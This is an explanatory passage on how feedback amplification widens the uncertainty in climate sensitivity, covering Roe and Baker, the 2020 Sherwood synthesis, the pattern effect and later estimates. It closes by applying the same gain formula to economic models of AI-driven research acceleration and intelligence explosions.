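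The errors in f may not be symmetric. The usual argument for symmetry relies on the central limit theorem, by which a sum of many independent quantities tends toward a bell curve. Zaliapin and Ghil (2011), in *Reply to Roe and Baker's comment on "Another look at climate sensitivity"*, objected that nobody had explained why f should behave like such a sum. A few months later, Roe and Armour still appealed to the theorem, arguing that the climate has many feedbacks. But the objection has force because one feedback, clouds, supplies most of the spread, although clouds themselves involve several processes. Zaliapin and Ghil added that the long tail requires a distribution of f that is broad as well as symmetric. If f is known narrowly, or if its errors lean toward low values, the tail shrinks or disappears.

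The feedbacks may not be independent either. Huybers (2010), in *Compensation between Model Feedbacks and Curtailment of Climate Sensitivity*, found that models with strong cloud feedback tend to have weaker feedbacks from ice and water vapour. The 12 model runs he studied gave a 95% range of 2.1 to 5.5 °C. When he removed this compensation, the range widened to 1.9 to 8 °C, almost entirely at the upper end. If the real climate has the same compensation, it removes much of the upper tail. If modellers introduced it while adjusting their models to match observations, the models agree more closely than they should.

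### Feedbacks that change as the planet warms

The formula assumes that each degree of warming triggers as much feedback as the one before. Zaliapin and Ghil (2010), in *Another look at climate sensitivity*, called this an inappropriate simplification. They added a term that grows with the square of the warming T. For a doubling of carbon dioxide, the balance becomes

4 = 3.3 × (1 − f) × T + a × T²

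where a measures how quickly the feedbacks weaken. When f is small, the squared term makes little difference. When f is close to 1, the first term on the right nearly vanishes, and the squared term is all that holds the temperature down. At f = 1 the simple formula gives infinite warming, but this one gives √(4/a), which is 6.3 °C if a is 0.1 and 2 °C if a is 1. The explosion at f = 1 is gone, and with a large enough a most of the lopsidedness goes too.

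The result therefore depends on the size of a. In *another look at climate sensitivity* (2010), a blog post about the paper, the climate scientist James Annan called the point elegant but noted that high sensitivities remain possible if the nonlinearity is small. In *Comment on "Another look at climate sensitivity" by Zaliapin and Ghil (2010)*, Roe and Baker (2011) collected twelve estimates of a from climate-model studies. The values ranged from about −0.06 to 0.06, while Zaliapin and Ghil had plotted 0.1, 1 and 10. Four of the twelve were negative, which means that feedbacks strengthen as the planet warms, making the tail longer.

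Roe and Baker wrote that *a* would have to be almost ten times larger to matter much. Roe and Armour's calculations a few months later give that position less support. The largest value found in models, 0.06, already lowers the asymmetry score from 4 to 2.8. A value of 0.11, a little under twice as large, lowers it to 2 and eliminates the tail above roughly 8 °C, the part that people worry about most. Removing the asymmetry altogether would take a value of 1.2, twenty times the largest in the models. The evidence on *a* therefore favours Roe and Baker's simple formula for warming of a few degrees, but leaves it doubtful for the most extreme values.

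In the discussion section of *Another Look at Climate Sensitivity*, Zaliapin and Ghil wrote that the question in Roe and Baker's title "still remains open".

### What amplification accounts for

Amplification accounts well for the upper tail. It is why studies of past warming could, by 2007, exclude values below 1.5 °C but not values well above 4.5 °C. The effect was just as strong in 2021, when Forster and colleagues estimated climate sensitivity from the thermometer record. They got 2.5 °C, with a 90% range of 1.6 to 4.8 °C, assuming that feedbacks will stay as they have been. Allowing for k to fall by 0.5 ± 0.5 as the geographical pattern of warming changes raised the lower end of the range to 1.7 °C and the upper end to 13.8 °C.

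The low values in the IPCC's range came from evidence such as the small observed warming, not from amplification. At a sensitivity of 1.5 °C, f is 0.2 and the gain is only 1.25, so an error in f has little effect on the result. In Roe and Baker's typical case, the value one deviation below the centre is 2.5 °C, a degree higher than the bottom of the 1979 and 2013 ranges. Their forecast about the next report held for the upper end, which stayed at 4.5 °C, but not for the lower end, which went back down to 1.5 °C.

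A fixed formula also cannot explain why the range failed to narrow. The formula converts uncertainty in f into a range of warming, so if the uncertainty had shrunk, the range would have shrunk at least in proportion. The range could stay wide for decades only if the uncertainty in f stayed large too, or if the IPCC did not use what researchers had learned. A little evidence suggests that the uncertainty in f stayed large. Roe and Baker cite a 2003 comparison of models in which f had a standard deviation of 0.14, hardly different from the 0.13 of 2006, although three years is a short time and the two comparisons used different sets of models. To explain why the deviation was not falling, we have to return to clouds and aerosols.

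Nearly all of the deviation comes from ignorance, which research can reduce. Some scientists thought that part of it could never go away, because Roe and Baker listed "inherent variability" in the strength of the feedbacks as one of its possible meanings, and research cannot remove variability of that kind. But when modellers rerun the same model from different starting weather, they get almost the same climate sensitivity, so inherent variability can explain very little of the deviation.

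The IPCC later narrowed its range. The earlier range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C corresponds to values of f from 0.20 to 0.73, and the 2021 range of 2.5 to 4 °C corresponds to 0.52 to 0.70. The change cut about 0.32 from the bottom of the range of f and only 0.03 from the top. Amplification makes even that small cut at the top hard, because it required distinguishing an f of 0.70 from one of 0.73. Roe and Armour had written in 2011 that further progress on the tail would probably have to come from combining several estimates or from looking beyond global averages. Combining four independent estimates of f, each with a standard deviation of 0.13, would reduce the standard deviation to 0.065.

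## What narrowed climate sensitivity in 2020 and 2021

Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020), in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, combined several estimates, as Roe and Armour had recommended. The project grew out of a 2015 workshop, and its 25 authors included specialists in clouds, thermometer records and ancient climates. Few scientists fully understand more than one or two of these fields. They found a 66% chance that climate sensitivity lies between 2.6 and 3.9 °C, a range less than half as wide as the IPCC's in 2013. A year later the IPCC gave a range of 2.5 to 4 °C.

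### Multiplying probabilities

The team did not average earlier estimates or look for a range that would cover them all. It went through the possible values of climate sensitivity and asked, for each one, how probable the evidence would be if that value were true. Statisticians call this probability the likelihood. The team then multiplied:

probability of a value ∝ prior × likelihood of the process evidence × likelihood of the historical record × likelihood of the ancient climates

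The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The prior is the probability a researcher assigns to the value before looking at the evidence. Process evidence is what researchers know about the individual feedbacks, especially those from clouds.

This method can produce a narrow range from ranges that differ, which a review panel can't do if its range has to cover every result. Suppose one body of evidence shows that sensitivity is above 3 °C and another shows that it is between 0 and 4 °C. If both are right, sensitivity must be between 3 and 4 °C.

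Several weak pieces of evidence can also combine into strong evidence. By the team's figures, the ice age evidence is about 0.35 times as probable if sensitivity is 6 °C as it is at the best-fitting value. The ratio is about 0.4 for the evidence from a warm period three million years ago and about 0.35 for the process evidence. None of these alone would persuade anyone to dismiss 6 °C, but multiplied together they come to about 0.05.

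The multiplication is valid only if the errors are independent. Sherwood and colleagues explain this with thermometers. Adding a second thermometer of a different type reduces the error, but reading the same one twice does not. If both thermometers came from the same manufacturer, one would have to find out why they go wrong to know whether their errors are independent.

(For practical reasons the team estimated a close relative of climate sensitivity, which extrapolates from the first 150 years after a sudden rise in carbon dioxide. Its 66% range for the traditional quantity was 2.6 to 4.1 °C.)

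### What each kind of evidence excluded

The process evidence counts most clearly against low values, because it suggests that clouds, taken together, amplify warming. The other feedbacks are known well enough that sensitivity could be below about 2 °C only if clouds reduced the warming. Low clouds over tropical oceans thin out as the water warms, high clouds rise and trap more heat, and low clouds over land dry out in the warm season. For several of these changes, researchers had satellite observations and simulations detailed enough to calculate the air movements in and around the clouds. Those simulations cover only small areas, but they partly avoid the old problem that many clouds are too small for a global model to represent. Adding up all the feedbacks gave a k (the extra heat sent to space per degree of warming) of 1.30 watts per square metre, with a standard deviation of 0.44. That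 alone implies a 66% range of 2.3 to 4.6 °C for sensitivity.

A sum of separate feedbacks could miss one that nobody has thought of, so the team compared its total with satellite measurements of how the whole planet's heat loss varies between warmer and cooler years. One such estimate of k was 1.18 ± 0.58 for 2001 to 2013, close to the team's figure. Adding two more years of data reduced it to 0.27 ± 0.47. The two results are statistically compatible, but the drop shows that a short satellite record is weak evidence about k.

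The historical record excludes low values even more firmly. By 2006–2018 the world was about 1.03 °C warmer than in the 1860s and 1870s. The team estimated the forcing over that period at 1.83 watts per square metre, less than half of what doubled carbon dioxide produces, and the ocean was still absorbing heat, so more warming was to come. A sensitivity of 1.5 °C would require aerosols to have caused almost no cooling, or the future pattern of ocean warming to be very different from what researchers expect. The record excludes almost no high values. The team could not rule out a net forcing close to zero, and it judged that even a sensitivity of 20 °C was consistent with the historical evidence alone.

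The best evidence against high values comes from the Last Glacial Maximum, the coldest part of the last ice age, about 20,000 years ago. Proxies suggest that the planet was 5 °C colder than before industrialisation, give or take 1 °C. The forcing was about −8.4 watts per square metre, twice as large as the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide and opposite in sign. Ice sheets contributed 3.2 of this by reflecting sunlight, lower carbon dioxide contributed 2.3, and the rest came from sparser vegetation, dust and other greenhouse gases. Under a forcing that large, a very sensitive planet should have cooled by much more than 5 °C. The table applies the team's equation to the team's central values, which allow for somewhat weaker feedbacks in a cold climate.

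| Climate sensitivity | Implied cooling in the ice age |
|---|---|
| 2 °C | 4.0 °C |
| 3 °C | 5.5 °C |
| 4.5 °C | 7.1 °C |
| 6 °C | 8.1 °C |

Sensitivities above 4.5 °C therefore imply an ice age colder than nearly all the reconstructions show. Such a value could still be right if the ice sheets and dust had much less effect than most studies find. The team's uncertainty of ±2 watts per square metre partly allows for this, so the likelihood at 6 °C falls only to about a third. The ice age is limited evidence against very high values, but it is stronger than any other single line of evidence.

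The warm period is the mid-Pliocene, 3.3 to 3 million years ago, when the air held roughly as much carbon dioxide as in recent decades and the planet was perhaps 3 °C warmer than before industrialisation. The evidence from this period fits best with a sensitivity of 3.2 °C. It is useful partly because its weaknesses differ from those of the ice age evidence. Bubbles in Antarctic ice preserve the ice age's air, so its greenhouse gases are well known and its ice sheets are the main difficulty. For the Pliocene, researchers have to infer carbon dioxide from the chemistry of fossil shells. The team also analysed a hot period 56 million years ago but left it out because any allowance for how feedbacks differed then would have been arbitrary.

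### The pattern effect

Researchers did not appreciate another weakness of the historical record until the 2010s. The heat the planet sends to space depends on where the warming happens as well as on the average temperature.

The tropical Pacific shows why. In the west, where the water is warmest, air rises and carries heat high into the atmosphere, from where it spreads across the tropics. Warming there increases the heat lost to space and puts warm air above cooler air elsewhere, which favours low clouds that reflect sunlight. Both effects partly limit the warming. In the east, sinking air keeps the warming near the surface, where it breaks up low clouds and lets in more sunlight, which causes further warming.

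Over the past century and a half, the eastern Pacific and the Southern Ocean have warmed little compared with the rest of the ocean. Climate models, theory and evidence from ancient climates all suggest that these regions will eventually catch up, partly because cold water from the deep ocean is delaying their warming. If so, clouds have been limiting warming only temporarily, and this "pattern effect" will make a sensitivity calculated from the historical record too low.

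Timothy Andrews and others measured its size in a simulation experiment that Sherwood and colleagues relied on. They ran six climate models with the sea temperatures that ships and satellites had recorded, and the models behaved as if climate sensitivity were between 1.6 and 2.1 °C. When they quadrupled carbon dioxide and let the same models calculate their own sea temperatures, sensitivity was between 2.4 and 4.6 °C. The cloud physics was the same in both cases, and only the pattern of warming differed.

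From this the team estimated a correction that lowers k by 0.5 ± 0.5, which the IPCC also used a year later. The correction raised the climate sensitivity that best fits the historical record from 2.5 to 3.8 °C and, because of amplification, made the upper tail much longer.

The correction holds only if the missing warming arrives. Models that calculate their own sea temperatures do not reproduce the observed pattern well, and nobody is sure why. If the pattern is partly a lasting response to carbon dioxide, sensitivity is closer to the uncorrected value. The simulations also have limits. *Statistical Noise and Missing Forcing Limit Estimates of Earth's Feedback* (2026) attributes some of them, as its title indicates, to noise and to forcings that the runs leave out.

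### How well the range survives changes

The team repeated its calculation with one ingredient or another removed or replaced.

| Calculation | 66% range (°C) | 90% range (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Main calculation | 2.6–3.9 | 2.3–4.7 |
| Without process evidence | 2.4–4.1 | 2.0–5.2 |
| Without the historical record | 2.3–3.7 | 2.0–4.6 |
| Without the ice age | 2.6–4.1 | 2.3–5.1 |
| Without any ancient climates | 2.6–4.6 | 2.2–6.4 |
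| With a different prior | 2.8–4.5 | 2.4–5.7 |
| With a different prior and no process evidence | 2.8–5.2 | 2.3–6.9 |

Sherwood and colleagues concluded that under any reasonable alternative the 66% range stays within 2.3 to 4.5 °C and the 90% range within 2 to 5.7 °C. Those wider limits are arguably the more honest result to report. They do not cover every row of the table, because the team considered it too extreme to discard everything known about feedbacks. They also mostly allow for only one thing going wrong at a time, and the last row shows how much wider the range becomes when two change together.

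The prior made a surprisingly large difference. The main calculation treated all feedback strengths as equally probable, while the alternative treated all sensitivities up to 20 °C as equally probable. The alternative raised the top of the 66% range by 0.6 °C. Removing all the evidence from ancient climates raised it by 0.7 °C, and removing the process evidence raised it by only 0.2 °C. The team preferred its main prior because using the alternative means assuming, without evidence, that feedbacks tend to cancel one another. For example, someone who held the alternative prior and then learned that melting ice strongly amplifies warming would have to conclude that clouds probably amplify it less.

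Sherwood and Forest infer that agreement about priors could by itself remove much of the apparent uncertainty. They trace some of the disagreement to different ideas of what a probability is. Some scientists think of it as what a person would bet serious money on, and others as the output of a calculation from stated assumptions. Strong enough data would make the choice of prior matter less.

The team also looked for errors that two lines of evidence might share, since all of them use climate models somewhere. Some shared errors are harmless. For example, a mistake about how strongly aerosols cool the planet would push the historical and ice age estimates in opposite directions, because aerosols offset the warming of the twentieth century but added to the cooling of the dusty ice age. The only worrying error was in the pattern of ocean warming. If models have that pattern wrong, the historical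 estimate and the process estimate are both too high. Allowing for this widened the 90% range based on those two lines alone only slightly, from 2.2–6.9 °C to 2.1–7.4 °C. However, the calculation can only include shared errors that somebody has thought of.

### New evidence or a new method?

Sherwood and Forest say that the narrowing came partly from new evidence and partly from the new approach, but they don't quantify either. The table allows a rough guess. Understanding of clouds had advanced the most, yet even without any process evidence the 66% range is only 1.7 °C wide, compared with 3 °C in 2013 and 1.3 °C in the full calculation. This suggests that about three quarters of the narrowing would have happened without the process evidence. With the other prior, the share is a little under half. Neither figure isolates the effect of the new approach, because the data on past climates had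 also changed since 2013, and because the IPCC gave its range a probability of at least 66%, so that range may have been wider than necessary.

Some of the new evidence increased the uncertainty. With the aerosol estimate from the IPCC's 2013 report, the historical record would have given a 90% range of 1.7 to 5.1 °C before any correction for the pattern effect. With a newer estimate, which allowed for stronger aerosol cooling, the range became 1.9 to 14.4 °C, so the historical record was less informative than it had seemed. The overall range still narrowed because other evidence limited the high values, and because the pattern effect explained why the historical estimates had been lower than those from other evidence.

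James Annan and Julia Hargreaves, who both joined the later project, had already used the same mathematics in 2006 to combine thermometer records with evidence from ancient climates. Sherwood and colleagues say the range narrowed mainly because new analysis and understanding let them combine the evidence "in a way the community was not ready to do previously". So part of the change was in what scientists were willing to accept. Many had distrusted evidence from ancient climates, and the joint project required specialists to examine one another's work and agree on how uncertain it was.

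Nearly all of the secure improvement is at the lower end. The main calculation raised the bottom of the 2013 range by 1.1 °C and lowered the top by 0.6 °C, but the cautious range of 2.3 to 4.5 °C has the same upper limit as the Charney report's.

### The IPCC's range and its models

The IPCC adopted approximately the same result in 2021. Its *AR6 WGI Headline Statements* attribute the narrower range to better knowledge of climate processes, ancient climates and the response to increasing forcing. Evidence from the historical record and from ancient climates was informative at only one end of the range, so the IPCC used it to state one-sided limits, such as a value that sensitivity very probably exceeds. The IPCC's "very likely" range was 2 to 5 °C, with high confidence in the lower bound but only medium confidence in the upper.

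Meanwhile, the spread of sensitivities among climate models had widened, despite forty years of improvement to the models. Sherwood and colleagues cite a comparison in which the previous generation ranged from 2.1 to 4.7 °C and the new generation from 1.8 to 5.6 °C. If the panel had still judged sensitivity mainly by this spread, as it did in 1990, it would have had good reason to widen its range.

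The IPCC no longer treated the spread among models as a measure of what scientists knew. Each model is one group's attempt to simulate the climate, and the groups share ideas and simplifications, so the proportion of models that give a result is not the probability that it is right. Models at both extremes also fitted the other evidence poorly. The IPCC therefore based its temperature projections on observed warming and its own assessment of sensitivity as well as on the models. It also reported many effects by level of warming, partly because the spread had widened, according to Sherwood and Forest. A model that warms too fast can still help show how rainfall changes at 2 °C of warming, even if it reaches 2 °C twenty years too early.

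### Whether the narrowing has held

Papers since 2021 have argued for both lower and higher values. The largest downward revision came from Nicholas Lewis, an independent researcher. In 2022 he reused the 2020 method with different inputs and a different kind of prior, and got a 66% range of 1.75 to 2.7 °C, most of it below the IPCC's range. He also reported errors in the original calculation. Sherwood and Forest reply that these were differences of opinion about method and had little effect on the result. They attribute his lower values mainly to his choices of evidence, since he rejected a large pattern effect and assumed less aerosol cooling. Both choices make the historical record count against high sensitivity. Sherwood is not a neutral judge, because Lewis's paper criticizes his own, but the dispute is about something observable. If the eastern Pacific catches up, Lewis's estimate will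 look too low.

James Hansen, whose models had supplied the top of the Charney range, and his colleagues argued in 2023 for a sensitivity of 4.8 ± 1.2 °C. They took the ice age to have been about 7 °C colder than the present warm period. With the 2020 team's forcing, and ignoring changes in the feedbacks, that much cooling would raise the simple ice age estimate only from 2.4 to 3.3 °C. Most of the remaining difference arises because Hansen's group treated dust as part of the climate's response and so counted a smaller forcing.

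Vincent Cooper and colleagues used the same ice age in 2024 to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. The 2020 synthesis had not applied a pattern effect to ancient climates because it lacked reliable maps of past temperatures. Cooper's group used newer reconstructions and found that the large northern ice sheets concentrated the cooling in regions where feedbacks are strongly amplifying. The climate therefore responded more strongly to ice age conditions than it will to carbon dioxide. Combining this finding with the other evidence gave a climate sensitivity of 2.9 °C, with a 66% range of 2.4 to 3.5 °C. If the result holds up, it is the most substantial progress on the upper end since 2020, although it relies on models and reconstructions that could be wrong.

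Satellites have recorded rapid growth in the planet's energy imbalance, the difference between the heat it absorbs and the heat it loses. In 2025 Gunnar Myhre and colleagues reported that climate models with sensitivities below 2.5 °C fail to reproduce the trend. This supports the bottom of the IPCC's range and counts against Lewis's lower estimate, but it gives less support to the top of the range. Sherwood and Forest had warned a year earlier that the size of the imbalance was already well known, and that the difficulty was inferring sensitivity from it while aerosol forcing remained so uncertain.

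New methods have also produced ranges much like the old one. *Finite-Response Complementarity in Fluctuation Constraints on Climate Sensitivity* (2026) estimates sensitivity from fluctuations in global temperature, using climate models to relate the two. Its estimate is 3 °C, with a 66% interval of 2.2 to 3.8 °C. The fluctuation measure has a correlation of 0.675 with sensitivity across the models, so it accounts for a little under half of the variation in sensitivity between them. Sherwood and colleagues left relationships of this kind out of their main calculation, partly because four out of five that researchers had found in older models failed in the next generation of models.

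Sherwood and Forest reviewed the studies available by late 2023 and concluded that the 2020 and 2021 ranges were still about right. They found no agreement among credible studies that sensitivity should be higher or lower. Several authors claimed smaller uncertainty but did not allow for structural uncertainty (the chance that their method was unsound). For instance, one study of low clouds assumed, without testing it, that regional changes in cloud carry over to the whole globe. Where several methods are defensible, Sherwood and Forest recommend averaging over them, which gives a wider range than choosing one.

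The IPCC's likely range is half as wide as the Charney report's, but its upper end, which matters most to anyone worried about catastrophe, is 4 °C, down only from 4.5 °C more than four decades ago. *Learning Climate Sensitivity from Future Observations, Fast and Slow* (2025) states that the likely range has not narrowed significantly since the Charney report. That is a fair description of the upper end, but it is hard to reconcile with the halving of the range.

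### Sensitivity after emissions fall

In 2015 the economist Chris Hope estimated that halving the uncertainty in a measure of climate sensitivity would save the world $10 trillion on average, if governments used the knowledge as well as possible. The benefit depends on what governments do about emissions, and Sherwood and Forest point out that sensitivity becomes less informative as emissions fall.

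If emissions stay high, climate sensitivity largely determines how severe warming becomes. If carbon dioxide emissions reach net zero, oceans and plants slowly remove some of the gas from the air, and the forcing declines. The heat that the surface passes to the deep ocean roughly balances the remaining forcing, so surface temperature stays about level. Sensitivity affects how much the planet warms before net zero but has little influence afterward.

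Aerosols then become the larger concern. Most come from the same chimneys and exhausts as carbon dioxide, and they wash out of the air within weeks. Ending the emissions would therefore quickly remove their cooling effect, and the extra warming could threaten the Paris Agreement's temperature goals. Once the warming and total forcing up to that point are known, the size of this extra warming depends on how strongly aerosols have been cooling the planet, not on climate sensitivity. Researchers had previously valued estimates of aerosol cooling mainly as a step toward estimating sensitivity.

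## Whether takeoff models amplify uncertainty in the same way

The philosopher Toby Ord explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that several recent models of takeoff start from an equation the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research improves technology. If AI does part of the research, the equation leads to the gain formula that Roe and Baker used for the climate. But the feedback factor may be greater than 1 if AI does all of it, and we can't use the climate as a guide to what happens in that case.

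### The standard model

Let A be the efficiency of AI software and R the amount of research. The model is

growth rate of A = R^a · A^(−b)

The exponent a describes how much a larger research effort speeds up progress. If a is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. In practice, researchers duplicate some of each other's work, so economists usually assume a is below 1. If a is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers. The exponent b describes how much harder it becomes to find improvements as the software gets better. If b is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate unless the amount of research rises.

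For growth to stay steady, R^a has to rise exactly as fast as A^b. This happens when A doubles a/b times for every doubling of R, so a/b is the returns to research, r. This matches the earlier definition because, while research grows steadily, the yearly amount and the total ever done double together. Suppose a is 1 and r is 1.2, which makes b about 0.83. Software that has become twice as efficient then needs 78% more research to keep improving at the same rate.

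### When AI does part of the research

Now let better software add to the research:

R = N · A^v

N stands for everything from outside the loop, such as new staff and new chips, and grows at rate n. The exponent v describes how strongly research responds to software efficiency. If v is 0.5, doubling software efficiency increases R by 41%.

If software grows steadily at a rate g, research grows at n + v·g, and software grows r times as fast as research. So g = r·(n + v·g), which rearranges to

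g = r·n / (1 − r·v)

Without feedback, software's growth rate would be r·n. Feedback multiplies it by 1/(1 − r·v), which is the climate gain with f = r·v. The growth of outside inputs corresponds to the forcing, and the growth rate of software to the warming.

This formula is derived from the standard model and is not a published estimate, but its threshold agrees with published ones. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), a working paper by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, covers networks of technologies that improve one another. As Cunningham and colleagues summarise the result, growth accelerates on its own when the largest eigenvalue of a matrix of feedback strengths exceeds 1. If software is the only thing that accumulates, the matrix has a single entry, 1 − b + a·v, which exceeds 1 exactly when r·v does.

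The gain describes a steady state, which takes years to reach. The table assumes that r is 1.2, a is 1, outside inputs double every year, and v jumps from zero to the stated value overnight.

| v | f | Speed-up after one year | Eventual speed-up (the gain) | Time to get within 10% of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 years |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 4 years |
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 10 | 6 years |
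| 1 | 1.2 | 2.5 | No limit | – |

The eventual speed-up depends on f in the same way as warming does. At a gain of 10, a 1% error in r changes the eventual growth rate by about 10%, and raising v from 0.75 to 0.8 increases the gain from 10 to 25.

The speed-up after one year varies much less than the eventual gain, so near-term forecasts are easier to make, but long-term forecasts are harder to check against early data. Someone who measured a speed-up of 1.8 after a year, give or take 20%, could not tell whether growth would level off at a gain of 2.5 or continue without limit. Climate scientists had the same problem when they tried to estimate long-term warming from the thermometer record.

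A rough calibration by Cunningham and colleagues lets us estimate f. They find that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate the actual increase at about 9% since coding agents appeared, which makes f about 9/15, or 0.6, and the gain 2.5. If the 9% is off by three percentage points, the gain could be as low as 1.7 or as high as 5. Like the range for climate sensitivity, this one extends further above the central estimate than below it.

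An error of three percentage points in the 9% would be unsurprising, because the figure comes from engineers' reports of their own productivity. In a research note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors say the most uncertain link in the loop is the effect of AI capability on the pace of algorithmic progress, and they call the calibration a very loose first draft.

### When AI does all of it

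Suppose next that AI does all the research, so that v is 1, while the numbers of staff and chips stay fixed. Keep a at 1. When software efficiency doubles, the same chips do twice as much research, but improvements become 2^(1/r) times as hard to find. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table shows the result if the first doubling takes six months. (Davidson and Houlden used 0.4, 1.2 and 3.6 as their low, central and high values of r in 2025.)

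| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 | 9,000 years |
| 0.9 | 1.08 | 7.2 years |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years |
| 1.1 | 0.94 | 3.8 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3.1 years |
| 3.6 | 0.61 | 1.3 years |

Progress slows if r is below 1 and accelerates if r is above 1. When it accelerates, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into a finite period, about 4.6 years for an r of 1.2. Nobody expects infinite efficiency, so the model must fail before then.

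With v at 1, the feedback factor is simply r. Roe and Baker cut off the top of their bell curve, which removed values of f that were impossible for Earth, but a forecaster who did the same to r would remove the possibility in dispute. The steady progress of AI so far shows only that r·v was below 1 while AI did little of the research, not what happens as v approaches 1.

The threshold is less abrupt than it sounds, though. Values of 0.9 and 1.1 for r lie on opposite sides of it, but the time they imply for ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, differs only by a factor of about two. The gap becomes enormous only over many more doublings. A small error in r near 1 therefore matters much more for predicting whether growth will eventually explode than for predicting when software will be a thousand times as efficient.

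The uncertainty about timing is also skewed toward slow, less alarming takeoffs, whereas the climate formula is skewed toward alarming amounts of warming. Multiplying the central r of 1.2 by three shortens the time for ten doublings from 3.1 years to 1.3, while dividing r by three lengthens it to 9,000 years. The last figure assumes that nobody ever buys another chip. If outside inputs kept doubling every year, an r of 0.4 would lead to a steady rate of two doublings every three years.

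Knowing r would settle whether progress speeds up or slows down, but not how quickly, which also depends on a. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give an example in which a is 1.40 and b is 1.01, the averages of estimates from three fields of AI research. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the last. If the doubling time starts at 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast within about 17 months.

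An a of 1.40 is strange, because doubling the number of researchers would then make progress 2.6 times as fast. With an a of 1 and the same r of 1.39, the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months. With an a of 0.5, which allows for a lot of duplicated work, it takes about 44 months.

### Shortages of compute and of human researchers

All these calculations treat v as fixed, but it could fall as AI labour becomes plentiful, because research also needs inputs that better software does not supply.

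Experiments are the obvious example. AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which takes chips as well as thought. The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how easily extra labour can make up for missing experimental compute. Suppose that the two matter equally at first and that compute then stays fixed. If σ is below 1, even unlimited labour can raise research only to a ceiling:

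| σ | Most that unlimited labour can multiply research |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 512 |
| 1 or more | No ceiling |

The ceiling weakens the feedback long before research reaches it. With a σ of 0.5, v starts at 0.5 and drops to 0.09 once labour has grown tenfold. If r is 1.2, f drops from 0.6 to 0.11. Zaliapin and Ghil's squared term limited warming in a similar way, but the term appeared to be small in climate models. For AI, nobody yet has good evidence on the size of the effect, and the table shows how much the result changes between a σ of 0.8 and one of 0.9.

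This shortage resolves itself if small experiments stay informative, because more efficient software lets each experiment use less compute. But if a useful test always needs a certain fraction of the compute in the largest training run, a company with a fixed stock of chips can run only a fixed number of tests, however good its software gets. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, an explosion driven by software alone looks impossible in that case. They consider it unclear whether experiments must grow with the largest run. Researchers already extrapolate from very small training runs to large ones, and AI might learn to do it better.

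Tasks that AI cannot do, which Jones calls weak links, have a similar effect. If AI takes over 90% of research tasks and no task can make up for another, the human researchers can all move to the remaining 10%, and research speeds up at most tenfold. If tasks can partly make up for one another, the limit is higher. In the model Tadepalli uses, the limit is (1 − s)^(−1/(1 − σ)) times the original amount of research, where s is the share of tasks that AI can do and σ now describes substitution between tasks. At his central σ of 0.61, automating half the tasks allows at most a sixfold increase, and automating 90% allows at most about a 370-fold increase.

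This model also changes the condition for an explosion. In the standard model, enough copies of a mediocre researcher can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli points out that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. To avoid this, Tadepalli separates capability, which he defines as the share of research tasks AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research it does on those tasks per unit of compute.

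In the long run, greater AI efficiency and the ability to learn new tasks quickly are each useless without the other. If AI becomes ever more efficient but learns new tasks too slowly, the tasks left to humans limit overall progress. If AI learns new tasks quickly but becomes no more efficient, a company whose chips can do the work of 1,000 researchers still has only 1,000 researchers' worth of AI, spread over more tasks.

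An explosion therefore requires the returns to capability and to efficiency both to be above 1, so the smaller one determines the outcome. Tadepalli's central estimate for capability returns is 3.45, far above his 1.07 for efficiency. When he drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. Efficiency alone fell short in 37%, capability alone in 7%, and both in the remaining 7%. He warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges he chose to span the published evidence. His model also leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, which would lower the figure.

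The simulation is more useful as a guide to what researchers should measure. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fastest fifth. Learning the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the variance in whether an explosion occurs, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24%. Efficiency progress is therefore the largest source of uncertainty in this model, roughly as clouds were in the climate models.

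### Time, teamwork and limits to efficiency

Even with enough chips and no other bottlenecks, each cycle of the feedback loop takes time. Companies have to train a new system before it can do any research, and Chan and colleagues note that the largest training runs can take three months or more. The standard model leaves out this delay, so each improvement instantly helps to find the next one.

Ord studies what happens when improvement comes in steps. Audio feedback also builds in steps, but when the microphone is 30 metres from the loudspeaker, each step lasts only about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to cross the gap, and hardly anyone notices. Steps of several months are too long to ignore. Ord proves that efficiency can become infinite in finite time only if the steps shrink so fast that infinitely many fit into a finite period and the improvements add up without limit. Steps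 that last 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on shrink fast enough, but steps that last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on do not, because their total length grows without limit. If retraining always takes at least some minimum time, efficiency cannot become infinite in finite time, whatever the value of r.

That still permits very fast growth. Suppose a new generation arrives every three months and squares the efficiency of the last. Starting from 2, efficiency would rise to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 within a year. Ord finds it plausible that efficiency would instead grow more slowly, by a constant proportion each generation. Growth would then speed up while AI shortened the time between generations, settle at a fast but steady rate once that time could get no shorter, and finally level off. He adds that making AI research ten times as fast could be dangerous even without further acceleration.

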